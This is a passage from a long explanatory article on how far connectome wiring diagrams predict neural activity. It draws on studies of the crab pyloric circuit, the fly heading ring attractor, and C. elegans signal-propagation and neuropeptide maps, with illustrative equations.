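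Simulations cannot establish that last step. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models was suited to finding out how real circuits are built. Measurements from living tissue are better evidence, and they support Prinz and colleagues. In the crab's LP neuron, three potassium currents differ two- to fourfold between animals. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the parameters that matter for the circuit's activity, and infers that each animal has arrived at its own solution.

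Degeneracy makes it risky to average measurements across animals. If a circuit needs the product of two conductances to equal 1, it will work in an animal with values of 0.5 and 2, and also in one with 2 and 0.5. Averaging the two animals gives 1.25 for each conductance, a product of 1.56, and a circuit with those values may not work. Worm modellers, including Morrison and Young, routinely average across recordings.

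It also limits what we can learn from a successful fit. According to Marder, crabs cope well with large changes in temperature, acidity and potassium, but under extreme conditions their rhythms break down in ways that reveal hidden differences between individual animals. Two models fitted to the same normal behaviour may likewise behave differently only under conditions that nobody used for the fit.

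The result does not depend on a loose definition of "similar". *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) evolved simplified pyloric circuits on a computer and kept only those whose bursts had similar timing and the same order. Among these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

*Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which analyses a pyloric model with 31 unknown conductances, notes that neural systems can be robust to some parameter changes and highly sensitive to others. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) tested which kind of conductance matters more. They used a search algorithm to find 100 sets of conductances that reproduced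 the measured rhythm. Each set had 34 values: 27 for currents through the cells' own membranes and seven for synapses. They then randomly changed either all the membrane values or all the synaptic ones, widening the range in steps until values could fall anywhere from zero to double the original. At each step they ran 1,000 trials per model, and an automatic classifier determined whether the rhythm had survived.

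In all 100 models, the rhythm was more sensitive to changes in the membrane conductances than to changes in the synapses. Part of the difference may come from the design, since each membrane trial changed 27 values and each synapse trial changed only seven. Still, a modeller who had this circuit's connectome and the measured strength of every synapse would lack the membrane conductances, to which the rhythm is most sensitive.

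### What recordings can recover

Haspel and colleagues conclude from the work of Prinz and colleagues that it is "essentially impossible" to estimate from behaviour, or even from ongoing neural activity, how neurons interact. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) are more optimistic about a narrower problem. They asked whether a modeller who knows the connections and has recorded some of the neurons can predict the activity of the rest.

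Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested this with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, stood in for the animal. The other, the student, had the same connections but not the same neuron properties, such as how easily each neuron becomes active (its bias) and how steeply its output rises with its input (its gain). They adjusted these properties until the student matched the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons, then compared the two networks on the remaining neurons. Two of the teachers used real connectomes, one from a movement circuit in the fly larva and one from the adult fly's heading circuit.

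With too few recordings, many different students fit the recorded activity equally well but make different predictions for the unrecorded neurons. A small number of recordings was nevertheless enough to predict those neurons well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns in the activity. If a thousand neurons all rise and fall together, their activity has one dimension. Students without the connectome failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. The theory also indicates which neurons to record first.

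In the two-neuron pair, a recording can make up for not having measured the synapses' strength. Suppose a modeller knows that there are ten synapses each way, all equally strong, but does not know how strong. If a recording shows that $x$ is 0.67, then $w=1/x-1$, or about 0.5, and $y$ must also be 0.67. If the recording shows that $x$ is 1, and the synapses have any effect at all, then $y$ must be silent, but $w$ could be anything from 1 upwards.

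In that second case the modeller can predict the activity without knowing the strength, which matters only if someone disturbs the circuit. If an experimenter gradually reduced the input to the active neuron, the silent one would become active again once $x$ fell below $1/w$, which is 0.5 if $w$ is 2 but 0.83 if $w$ is 1.2. A model can therefore pass a test on recorded activity and still respond wrongly to an intervention. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that passive recordings often do not determine the parameters of brain models in general, so modellers also need data from experiments that stimulate or silence neurons.

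Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's test was easier than the real task in two ways. The student and teacher networks used the same equations, whereas any model of an animal simplifies the real cells. The only unknowns in the test were the properties of single neurons, but in the worm the signs and strengths of most connections are also unknown.

### The fly's heading ring

The fruit fly's heading circuit is the best evidence that wiring can largely determine function. Its main cells, just under 50 EPG neurons, form a ring. A bump of activity covers part of the ring, moves round it as the fly turns, and persists for a while in the dark. The bump sustains itself because nearby EPG neurons excite one another, partly through other cells, while inhibitory Δ7 neurons suppress the opposite side of the ring. PEN neurons shift the bump when the fly turns.

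The bump must be able to rest at any angle to store any heading. A circuit with this property is called a ring attractor, and it needs the same kind of exact balance as the two-neuron pair at $w=1$. If the weights are slightly wrong, the bump fades, spreads or slides towards a few favoured angles. Real wiring is irregular, so one might expect a model built directly from a connectome to fail.

In *From Synapses to Dynamics*, Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) estimated the unknown parameters for each cell type instead of for each neuron and synapse. They started from the raw connectivity, which departs noticeably from an ideal ring, and with minimal tuning obtained a network that held its heading and followed a range of turning speeds.

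In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) measured how wide the range of workable values is. Liu modelled 155 neurons from the FlyWire connectome and tried 400 combinations of six unmeasured parameters. In each, the model received a cue at one of 12 angles and then had to keep its bump in simulated darkness. It succeeded in 42% of the combinations, far more often than with scrambled wiring. The balance between the overall strengths of excitation and inhibition mattered most. The test was somewhat generous because Liu scaled each neuron's inputs by their total, which evens out some differences between cells.

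Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024), in *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, help to explain how an exact balance can be so easy to find. They modelled only the EPG and Δ7 neurons, grouped each type into eight compartments, and averaged the synapse counts to make the ring perfectly regular. They then multiplied the counts by four scale factors, one for each pairing of cell types (EPG to EPG, EPG to Δ7, Δ7 to EPG and Δ7 to Δ7). When they varied the synapse counts at random by up to about 90%, they could almost always restore the ring attractor by adjusting these factors. Only about 15% of randomly generated regular wiring patterns could be tuned this way. On this account, the wiring only has to be roughly right, because the exact balance can be reached by precisely tuning the four scale factors.

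Even for this circuit, Biswas and colleagues found three solutions that were about equally good matches for the EPG activity they had imaged in four flies. The solutions have eight, six or four of the Δ7 groups active, so recording those neurons could show which one the fly uses.

The required precision determines how exact the tuning must be. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks based on the wiring of four flies to hold a heading. After 40 simulation steps, the networks' errors were between 0.3 and 1.6 degrees. Changing all the weights by 1% raised the errors to between 10 and 28 degrees. The equation for the two-neuron pair shows why. At $w=1.01$, a difference grows by 1% in each time constant, so after 40 time constants it is about 50% larger.

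Networks that Yad and Nabila trained with noise were less fragile but also less precise. At a moderate noise level, the typical error was 11.7 degrees. Weakening all the weights by 5% raised it to 25 degrees, compared with 67 degrees for networks trained without noise. Imaging data show that the compass in real flies also drifts gradually in the dark, so models probably shouldn't aim for near-perfect precision. Liu's result is compatible with this fragility, because a bump can persist even if it drifts more than a degree from where it began.

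The fly presumably keeps its circuit tuned somehow. *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models* proposes a learning rule that adjusts the synapses during development, using external cues to correct the fly's internal sense of direction. Biswas and colleagues suggest that feedback from the circuit's activity could adjust the scale factors. If either is right, a modeller could simulate the tuning process instead of measuring its results.

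### Repeated cells and unique cells

The heading ring and the pyloric circuit differ mainly in how much their function depends on the arrangement of similar cells. In the ring, the same few cell types repeat around a circle, and the circuit stores a position on that circle. The connectome shows this arrangement, and a model can use one parameter value for every cell of a type. The pyloric rhythm depends on when each of a few dissimilar cells starts and stops firing, and their ion channels strongly influence this timing. The pyloric connectome shows which cells inhibit each other but leaves much of the timing undetermined.

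By this measure the worm is closer to the crab. Its 302 neurons belong to 118 classes, fewer than three per class, so sharing parameters within a class reduces their number relatively little. The reduction is much larger in the fly's visual system. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons of 65 types with only 734 free parameters, compared with the rough count of 7,654 given earlier for 279 worm neurons. The larger nervous system may well be easier to constrain, provided that cells of the same type behave alike.

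Sharing parameters does not remove all degeneracy. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model to detect motion in video. Liu points out that two groups of these versions performed almost equally well, with errors of 5.297 and 5.316, even though their motion-sensitive T4c cells responded best to opposite directions. A recording from a single T4c cell could show which group was right when task performance could not.

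The worm has an advantage in such recordings because experimenters can also stimulate its named neurons one at a time and see which others respond.

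## Signal flow measured in living worms compared with the wiring

This advantage was hard to use until 2021. A microscope could record much of a worm's head at once, but the neurons appeared as similar glowing dots, and matching each dot to a named neuron was slow and uncertain. In *NeuroPAL*, Yemini, Lin and colleagues (2021) engineered a strain in which each neuron carries a fixed combination of coloured fluorescent proteins. An experimenter can identify a neuron by its colour and position, and measure its activity with a separate protein, GCaMP.

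The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that when researchers became able to compare recordings of identified neurons with the connectome, they found no correlation between the two. Eviatar Yemini told the magazine that some colleagues could not believe the result, while others saw "a natural distinction between hardware and software". An independent team replicated the result the following year. In Yemini's unpublished data, the differences in wiring between male and hermaphrodite worms also do not match the differences in their brain activity.

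Manuel Zimmer's group at the University of Vienna had more success predicting activity from the wiring. The group imaged spontaneous activity, measured how strongly each pair of neurons' activity was correlated, and tested whether the connectome could predict the pattern (Simons Foundation, 2022). The useful predictors were features of the whole network. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, highly connected "hub" neurons and non-local features of the wiring relate strongly to the correlations across the brain, and inhibiting several hubs at once disrupts those correlations.

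Correlations are a weak test of wiring. If one neuron drives two others, the activity of those two rises and falls together even if no synapse connects them. A strong synapse from a neuron that stays silent produces no correlation. Better statistics can recover some of what correlations miss. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (Kinger, Bertram and colleagues, 2026), which Yemini co-wrote, used recordings from 21 worms to estimate how each neuron's activity affects the others a quarter of a second or more later. The links inferred this way, without using the wiring, matched the connectome better than those from existing methods.

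### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) triggered neural activity themselves. They bred worms whose neurons contain GCaMP in the nucleus, the NeuroPAL colours, and a pair of proteins that activate the cell under purple light. They placed each worm on a gel pad, held it almost still with plastic beads and a drug, and imaged its head twice a second. The worm stayed awake and its pharynx kept pumping.

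Every 30 seconds, software chose a neuron, mostly at random, and a laser spot about the size of one neuron activated it for up to half a second. Recordings lasted up to 40 minutes, long enough for 80 stimulations. Afterwards, the researchers identified the neurons by their colours.

For each pair of neurons, Randi and colleagues averaged the response over the 30 seconds after the stimulus and over all trials in 113 worms. They compared these responses with recordings made without stimulation. If a response was too large and consistent to be a chance fluctuation, they counted the pair as a functional connection, meaning that one neuron's activity has a measured effect on the other by any route. A separate test identified pairs with good evidence of no response, but many pairs passed neither test.

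The atlas covers 23,433 neuron pairs, 66% of those possible in the head. Some pairs were observed only once, others up to 59 times. Of the pairs covered, 1,310 (6%) are functional connections, though the statistical threshold implies that about 65 of these are false positives. Only 11% of the functional connections are inhibitory. The true share is probably higher, because calcium imaging can show inhibition only in a neuron that is already active.

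The atlas fits the wiring in several respects. Two neurons are more likely to respond to each other if they are directly connected, and the chance of a response falls with each extra step between them. For example, stimulating AVER, a neuron involved in backward movement, excites AVAR, to which it is connected by gap junctions and many chemical synapses. Functionally connected neurons are on average 2.1 steps apart by the shortest route through the wiring, so many signals must either pass through intermediate neurons or bypass the wiring.

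Randi and colleagues also found good evidence of *no* response in a large fraction of directly connected pairs, which is harder to reconcile with the connectome. Some of these connections may be negligible, since they counted a pair as connected if even one contact appeared in any of four connectomes. Witvliet and colleagues had found that such weak connections often differ from worm to worm.

### How well the wiring predicted the responses

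A synapse count describes only the direct link between two neurons, but a measured response may have travelled by several routes. Randi and colleagues therefore compared the atlas with a connectome-constrained model that simulates signals along all these routes. They took the model's connection strengths from synapse counts, the signs of the connections from gene expression, and the time constants from common assumptions. They then injected current into one model neuron at a time and recorded the peak voltage change in each of the others.

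Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly in the living worm, but the sizes of the responses agreed poorly. Randi and colleagues measured the agreement with the statistic $R^2$:

$$
R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_k (y_k-m\,x_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k-\bar y)^2}
$$

Here $y_k$ is the measured response of pair $k$, $\bar y$ is the average measured response, $x_k$ is the predicted change in voltage, and $m$ is the best-fit slope. Perfect predictions give an $R^2$ of 1, and guessing the average for every pair gives 0. The model scored below 0, so it did worse than guessing the average.

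The score makes the model look worse than it is, because the formula forces the fitted line through zero. Suppose a model predicts responses of 0, 0 and 1 for three pairs, and the measured responses are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The model correctly identifies the strongest pair, yet $R^2$ is −74, because two pairs responded when the model predicted nothing. Randi and colleagues also measured large responses in pairs where their model predicted almost none. A negative $R^2$ therefore shows that the model got the sizes of the responses wrong, but the wiring may still contain useful information.

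Wrong signs and strengths for the connections were an obvious possible explanation for the mismatch. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit AIY through glutamate, but excites it through a neuropeptide. Randi and colleagues fitted the signs and strengths to the measured responses, without adding any connections that the connectome lacks. The agreement improved but was still poor, so they looked for signals that travel outside the wiring.

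### Worms that release few neuropeptides

Neurons package neuropeptides, and transmitters such as dopamine and serotonin, in containers called dense-core vesicles. The protein UNC-31 helps these vesicles release their contents for extrasynaptic signalling, or communication outside synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms with most of the *unc-31* gene deleted.

The mutants kept many functional connections, as expected if most signals travel through synapses and gap junctions. But compared with normal worms, they had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and the wiring-based model predicted their responses somewhat better, though still poorly. Both differences suggest that neuropeptides carry some of the signals in normal worms.

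The clearest case is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing connections. Stimulating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, but the model predicted none. In the mutants these responses were weak or absent. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on single contacts that appear in only one of the four connectomes. All three types also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

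Randi and colleagues searched the whole atlas for neuron pairs with a functional connection in normal worms and good evidence of no response in the mutants. They found 53, about 4% of the functional connections. This is probably an undercount, because the search misses pairs that communicate through both neuropeptides and synapses. Signals between these pairs took about as long to arrive as in other functional connections, and some neuropeptide signals in the atlas took less than a second. Neuropeptides can therefore act almost like ordinary transmitters, as well as changing how excitable neurons are over longer periods.

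The smaller sample of mutants (18, against 113 normal worms) may explain part of the drop, because fewer of their responses could reach statistical significance. The mutants also grow up without UNC-31, so some responses may have disappeared because the neurons developed differently, not because a neuropeptide normally carries the signal.

Finally, Randi and colleagues returned to correlations in spontaneous activity. Synapse counts alone predicted these poorly, the model based on wiring did better, and a simulation built directly from the measured responses did best. The simulation needs no assumed strengths or time constants and includes the effects of neuropeptides. Its best score came from activating only six neurons, chosen because they gave the closest match, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

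### Modules and hubs

The two maps could still share an overall organisation even if individual connections differ. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) tested this on the 188 neurons of the head. They used an algorithm to sort the neurons of each map into modules, groups of neurons with similar patterns of connections.

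| | Wiring | Measured signals |
|---|---|---|
| Connections among the 188 neurons | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Modules | 20 | 6 |
| Odds that a left–right pair of neurons shares a module | 38 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Direction of flow | mainly from sensory towards motor neurons | no clear direction |

The modules in the two maps mostly did not match. Their similarity was 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Forcing the algorithm to find the same number of modules in both maps made the match worse. The pharynx was the exception, forming a clear module in both. Although it makes only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system, Dvali and colleagues found that signals link it to other modules much more than expected from its wiring.

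The most connected neurons differed too. Sixteen neurons form a densely interconnected group of hubs in the signalling map, but only two of them, AVEL and AVER, are also in the equivalent group in the wiring. Across all neurons, the number of wired connections correlated only weakly with the number of functional ones ($r=0.22$). Uneven sampling may account for some of this mismatch, because a neuron's number of functional connections correlated much more strongly with how often Randi and colleagues had observed it ($r=0.71$). But Dvali and colleagues argue that the hubs have more connections than this bias can explain.

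Much of the mismatch would appear even if every signal travelled along the wiring. Suppose neuron A excites B, and B excites C. The connectome then contains two connections, but the signalling map may contain three, because stimulating A also activates C. Both maps also record connections only as present or absent, so in the wiring a connection with one contact counts as much as one with fifty. Dvali and colleagues accept that including connection strengths might make the two maps more similar.

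When neuroscientists look for hubs, they often infer a neuron's importance directly from the wiring diagram. These results are a good reason not to do that, but they don't show whether a model could predict the signals by tracing them through the wiring.

### A model restricted to real connections

Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, built such a model. Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton had also produced the atlas and the study of modules. The new model is a linear dynamical system, which can be written as

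$$
x(t+1)=A\,x(t)+B\,u(t)+\varepsilon(t)
$$

where $x(t)$ lists the activity of all the neurons at time $t$, $u(t)$ is the laser stimulation, $B$ sets its effect on each neuron, and $\varepsilon(t)$ is random noise. The matrix $A$ contains the strengths of the connections. For two different neurons, $A_{ij}$ must be zero unless the connectome has a connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. The model learns the other values from recordings of stimulated worms.

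Such a model can produce responses between neurons that have no synapse between them. Suppose A excites B with a strength of 0.5, B excites C with a strength of 0.4, A has no synapse onto C, and no neuron's activity carries over from one step to the next. If A starts with an activity of 1, B reaches 0.5 after one step and C reaches 0.2 after two.

It also shows how a real connection can seem to have no effect. If A excites C directly with a strength of 0.2, and B inhibits C with a strength of 0.4 instead of exciting it, C rises to 0.2 after one step and falls to −0.2 after two. C's average response is zero, so a slow calcium signal might not show it at all.

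Creamer and colleagues tested the model on worms they had not used to fit it. Worms respond differently to the same stimulus, so even one group's responses predict another's imperfectly, which limits how accurate the model can be. The correlation between the model's predictions and the worms' responses was 92% of the correlation between two groups of worms. The model could also predict the activity of neurons hidden from it, using the activity of the others.

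The strongest evidence that the wiring matters comes from a control in which Creamer and colleagues shuffled the connectome but kept the same number of connections. The model then did much worse. A model free to connect any neuron to any other also performed poorly, according to The Transmitter. Such a model could in principle learn the real wiring, but with 188 neurons it would have to estimate 35,156 possible connections instead of about 3,250, and limited data would leave many of them poorly determined. Adding connections beyond those in the connectome did not improve the predictions.

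Mi, Xu and colleagues had already found a similar benefit with a different model, which predicted the activity of withheld worm neurons better when they restricted it to the connectome (*Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, 2022).

Randi and colleagues had also fitted the strengths of real connections but still got poor agreement, and it is less obvious why Creamer and colleagues succeeded. The scoring must explain part of the difference. Randi and colleagues compared their model with a perfect score of 1, which no model could reach on noisy data, while Creamer and colleagues compared theirs with the best score possible given the worms' own variability. The earlier model also relied on assumed time constants and a particular set of biophysical equations, which may have limited its fit whatever connection strengths were chosen.

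The three Princeton studies' results are compatible if the wiring determines which routes signals can take, while the signs, strengths and timing of the connections determine how much travels along each route. A road map without traffic counts does not show which junctions are busiest, but it helps in estimating the traffic on every road from counts on a few. Similarly, the connectome predicts responses poorly on its own but well when combined with recordings.

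Leifer concludes that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not involved, told The Transmitter that the work could be a significant advance, but that people can't tell where the causality in the model comes from. As with the crab circuit models, the fitted strengths might still be wrong. Buelow suggested testing the model on a better-understood part of the network, such as the sensory system.

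### The worms and the recordings

All of the atlas data come from worms that could barely move, so they had none of the changing sensations that crawling normally produces. Even when free, the strain moves at about 0.02 millimetres a second under the conditions of the experiment, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that its signals may also differ from those of normal worms.

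The dim imaging light left the worms with very little spontaneous activity. A linear model should do best under these conditions, when one modest stimulus disturbs an otherwise quiet brain. By itself, such a model cannot have two stable states, so it cannot produce the lasting switches between forward and backward movement that Morrison and Young reproduced with nonlinear neurons.

*Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that an atlas made by stimulating one neuron at a time also misses any effect that needs two neurons to be active together. The atlas gives only one value for each connection, although a connection's influence may change as the worm changes its behaviour. Randi and colleagues agree that future experiments should stimulate several neurons at once.

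Calcium is a slow and indirect measure of a neuron's voltage. At two images a second, the recordings cannot resolve fast signals between neurons. Because the sensor is in the nucleus, they also miss signals confined to one branch of a cell.

Averaging across worms may hide the most information. The same stimulus did not always produce a response, and the size, shape and even the sign of the response could change between trials and between animals. If a neuron is excited in half the worms and inhibited equally in the other half, its average response is zero. The 92% score also applies only to the part of the response that worms share, whereas a simulation of a particular worm would have to predict the rest as well.

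Variation between animals matters especially for neuropeptides, and Matthew Creamer told The Transmitter that it could lead researchers to underestimate how much signalling happens outside synapses. If hungry and well-fed worms release different neuropeptides, for example, averaging their data would blur the effects, and a model limited to the wiring would fit the averaged data nearly as well as one that included neuropeptides. Leifer's group plans to stimulate a neuron and then track neuropeptides with optical sensors. Leifer would also like to put worms into a chosen internal state, such as hunger, and see how the signals change.

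## Chemical modulation, learning and internal state

Hunger can change how a worm responds to its surroundings without changing any of its synapses. It alters the chemicals that the worm's neurons release, some of which act on cells that the releasing neuron doesn't touch. Most of these are monoamines, such as serotonin and dopamine, or neuropeptides. Few neurons make monoamines, but most make several neuropeptides.

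*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) reports at least 159 neuropeptide genes in the worm. Each gene encodes a long protein that enzymes cut into shorter peptides, and together the genes produce more than 300 peptides. Neurons release these peptides into the fluid between cells, where they spread over micrometres until they meet a matching receptor.

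These receptors are typically the slower kind described earlier, and they can alter a cell's ion channels or synapses for seconds to hours. Neurons release peptides together with ordinary transmitters, according to the 2026 review *Caenorhabditis elegans in neuroscience*. One cell can therefore send a fast signal to its synaptic partners and a slower one to more distant cells.

In the neuron equation, a modulator changes numbers that the connectome already leaves blank. A simple way to write its effect on the strength of a synapse is

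$$
w_{ij}(t)=w^0_{ij}\,\bigl[1+\alpha_{ij}M(t)\bigr]
$$

where $w^0_{ij}$ is the strength without the modulator, $M(t)$ is the modulator's concentration at the synapse, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the synapse's sensitivity to it. If the two mutually inhibiting neurons described earlier have a total strength $w$ of 0.8, they settle at equal activity. A modulator that doubles $w$ to 1.6 makes one of them silence the other, although no synapse has appeared or disappeared.

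### A map of possible peptide signals

Adding peptides to a model requires knowing which peptide activates which receptor. In 2012 the review *Neuropeptide GPCRs in C. elegans* counted 128 predicted peptide receptors in the worm, and biologists knew a matching peptide for only 22 of them. Isabel Beets and colleagues then tested 55,384 peptide–receptor combinations outside the animal and reported in 2023 that the peptide activated the receptor in 461 of them.

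Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, who included Beets, used these pairs to infer a "wireless" network. They kept the pairs in which a concentration of 500 nanomolar or less produced half the maximum effect, because experiments in living worms had confirmed interactions in that range. Several peptides can come from one gene, so this left 92 combinations of a peptide gene and a receptor gene. The group then looked up which neurons have each gene switched on. The number of peptide routes from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

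$$
N_{ij}=D_{ij}\sum_{k=1}^{92}L_{ik}\,R_{jk}
$$

where $L_{ik}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ expresses the peptide gene of combination $k$, $R_{jk}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ expresses the receptor gene, and $D_{ij}$ is 1 if the peptide could plausibly travel between them. All three are otherwise 0. The two neurons count as connected if $N_{ij}$ is at least 1. The highest value, 18, links the AVD interneurons with the oxygen-sensing neuron PQR.

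The choice of $D_{ij}$ requires a guess about how far peptides travel. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues rejected the strictest option, that a peptide reaches only neurons in contact with its source. For example, only the ASG neurons express the peptide gene *capa-1*, and their fibres run in one of the four layers of the nerve ring, the main bundle of nerve fibres in the head, but neurons in all four layers have that peptide's receptor. Of 23 receptors with a single known peptide, 21 occur in at least one neuron that touches no source of that peptide. This is good evidence that peptides spread beyond neighbouring neurons, unless the receptors also respond to unidentified peptides. The group therefore built one network that allows signals within the same nerve bundle and another that allows them within the same region of the body.

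| Network | Share of possible connections | Approximate number among 302 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% | 2,300 |
| Monoamines | 2.4% | 2,100 |
| Peptides, same bundle | 34% | 31,000 |
| Peptides, same body region | 44% | 40,000 |

Only 1,522 connections appear in both the synaptic and the peptide networks, about two thirds of the synaptic connections but no more than 5% of the peptide ones. The peptide network also includes neurons that are isolated in the synaptic map, such as the two CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses but without which a worm dies. In the peptide network that allows signals across a body region, every class of pharyngeal neuron receives at least 90% of its connections from outside the pharynx. This may explain why Dvali and colleagues measured more signalling between the pharynx and the rest of the head than they expected from the wiring.

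All of these connections are possible signals rather than observed ones. A neuron that expresses a peptide gene may release the peptide rarely, or in amounts too small to matter. The network does not show when release happens, whether it makes the receiving cell more or less active, or how long the effect lasts. One peptide from one set of neurons can also do two different jobs. When something touches a worm, its touch neurons release a burst of the peptide FLP-20, which briefly makes the animal more alert and active. Steady release of FLP-20 from the same neurons supports a long-term change in the smell circuits of worms that cannot sense touch. The network may also be missing connections, because many receptors have no known peptide and the group set a strict threshold for counting a gene as switched on.

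Measured signals are much sparser. Only 6% of the neuron pairs in Randi's atlas had a functional connection of any kind, and few of those connections clearly depended on neuropeptides. Most of the possible peptide connections may be inactive at any given moment. Others may have effects that the atlas could not detect, such as making a neuron more responsive to its other inputs without activating it. According to The Transmitter, the success of Creamer's wiring-based model implies that wireless signals account for only a fraction of responses. Creamer added that "for any individual connection it may be very important".

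### Circuits with several outputs

In the mid-20th century, biologists turned to animals with few neurons, hoping to combine anatomy and electrical recordings into a "functional wiring diagram" that would explain behaviour. *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide* attributes the slow progress toward this goal largely to modulators, which such diagrams omitted.

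The best-studied case is the crab's stomatogastric ganglion. Besides the pyloric rhythm, it produces the slower gastric mill rhythm, which drives chewing and runs only some of the time. Many of its neurons can take part in either rhythm, and modulators influence which one they join. Dopamine alone affects several of the pyloric neurons' ion channels, the strength of their synapses and where on the fibre spikes begin, according to the review *Dopamine*.

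Marder's group showed in a five-cell simulation how easily a neuron can switch between rhythms. Two cells kept a fast rhythm, two kept a slow one, and a fifth sat between the two pairs. The middle cell switched rhythms when the modellers weakened the gap junctions, the chemical synapses onto that cell, or the inhibition within each pair. A modulator could therefore produce the same switch by acting on any of the three.

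Bargmann and Marder argued in 2013 that a connectome contains many potential circuits and that modulators determine which of them an animal is using. In one of their examples, the worm's ADL neurons detect a pheromone. The neurons' chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while their gap junctions with a neuron called RMG promote gathering with other worms. When the peptide receptor NPR-1 is active in RMG, it suppresses the gathering circuit, so nobody could predict from the wiring alone whether a worm will approach or retreat.

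Bargmann and Marder also qualified the wiring diagram's success in explaining the touch reflex. The PLM touch neurons in the tail make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron, but only one, PVC, is essential for the response. PLM connects to PVC through just two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. The wiring diagram narrowed the search to 11 candidates, but ranking them by number of synapses would not have identified PVC.

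This argument still leaves the connectome with a large role, because both of ADL's circuits appear in it. In principle, a modeller could keep one map and use different parameters for each chemical state, but the number of states makes this difficult. Ten modulators that are each either present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and the worm has over 300 peptides.

In the crab, combining modulators at moderate concentrations made the pyloric rhythms of different animals more alike (*Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, 2024). If natural mixtures usually do this, individual differences matter less in a living animal than in a ganglion under a single modulator, and real mixtures may be easier to model. However, experimenters usually remove the ganglion from the crab, which cuts it off from hormones in the blood. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning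 of neural circuit modulation* (2025) reports that these hormones adjust the circuit's response to modulators according to whether the animal has fed. Parameters measured in a dish may therefore describe a state that the living crab rarely enters.

### Roaming and dwelling

A worm on a patch of the bacteria it eats alternates between roaming, when it moves fast and seldom turns, and dwelling, when it moves slowly and turns often. *Sensory neurons couple arousal and foraging decisions in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a third state, quiescence, which stress, moulting or a full meal can bring on. Behavioural states like these can last from minutes to hours, and they change how an animal perceives and responds to its environment (*A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*).

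Ben Arous, Laffont and Chatenay (2009), in *Molecular and Sensory Basis of a Food Related Two-State Behavior*, found that the share of time a worm spends roaming or dwelling depends on how much food is around it and what it has eaten before. The worm needs its main chemical-sensing neurons to prolong roaming, but to start dwelling it must also sense the food's nutritional value internally. Serotonin, insulin-like signals and the growth factor TGF-beta take part.

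Past meals affect a worm's behavior even after its food changes. According to the review *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, worms that have gone hungry dwell longer after returning to food, and worms that have eaten better bacteria are more likely to reject mediocre ones. Two simulated worms with the same wiring, parameters and current food would behave alike unless the model also tracked what each had eaten.

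A single number would probably be too crude a record of hunger or serotonin. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* notes that serotonin can have opposite effects on a worm's movement depending on where neurons release it. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that most brain models largely omit neuromodulation.

### Learning

Worms also learn. They become more attracted to smells they have met together with food, and they avoid chemicals and temperatures that they associate with harm. To reproduce this, a model needs a plasticity rule, an equation that changes the strength of a synapse according to the activity of the cells it joins. One of the simplest is

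$$
\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,x_i\,x_j
$$

which strengthens the synapse from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ whenever both are active, at a rate set by $\eta$. In brains with spikes, modellers often use spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse if the sending cell fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. They cannot simply borrow this rule for the worm's graded signals.

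Researchers make connectomes from dead tissue, which holds some of the results of learning but not the rule that produced them. Suppose two synapses in different animals both started at a strength of 1 and had reached 1.2 when the animals died. In one, the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1 and the cells were active together twice. In the other, $\eta$ is 0.02 and they were active together ten times. One more such event would have raised the first synapse to 1.3 but the second to only 1.22, yet even a perfect measurement of strength at death would not distinguish them. Micrographs provide less information still, because a synapse can gain receptors without looking different.

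A model without a plasticity rule can still hold a memory, but only while the activity that stores it lasts. The fly's heading circuit, for example, stores a direction as a bump of activity, with fixed synapses. If a worm model with fixed synapses receives odour and food signals together and its activity then returns to rest, it will respond to the odour exactly as it did before the pairing.

### Differences between individual worms

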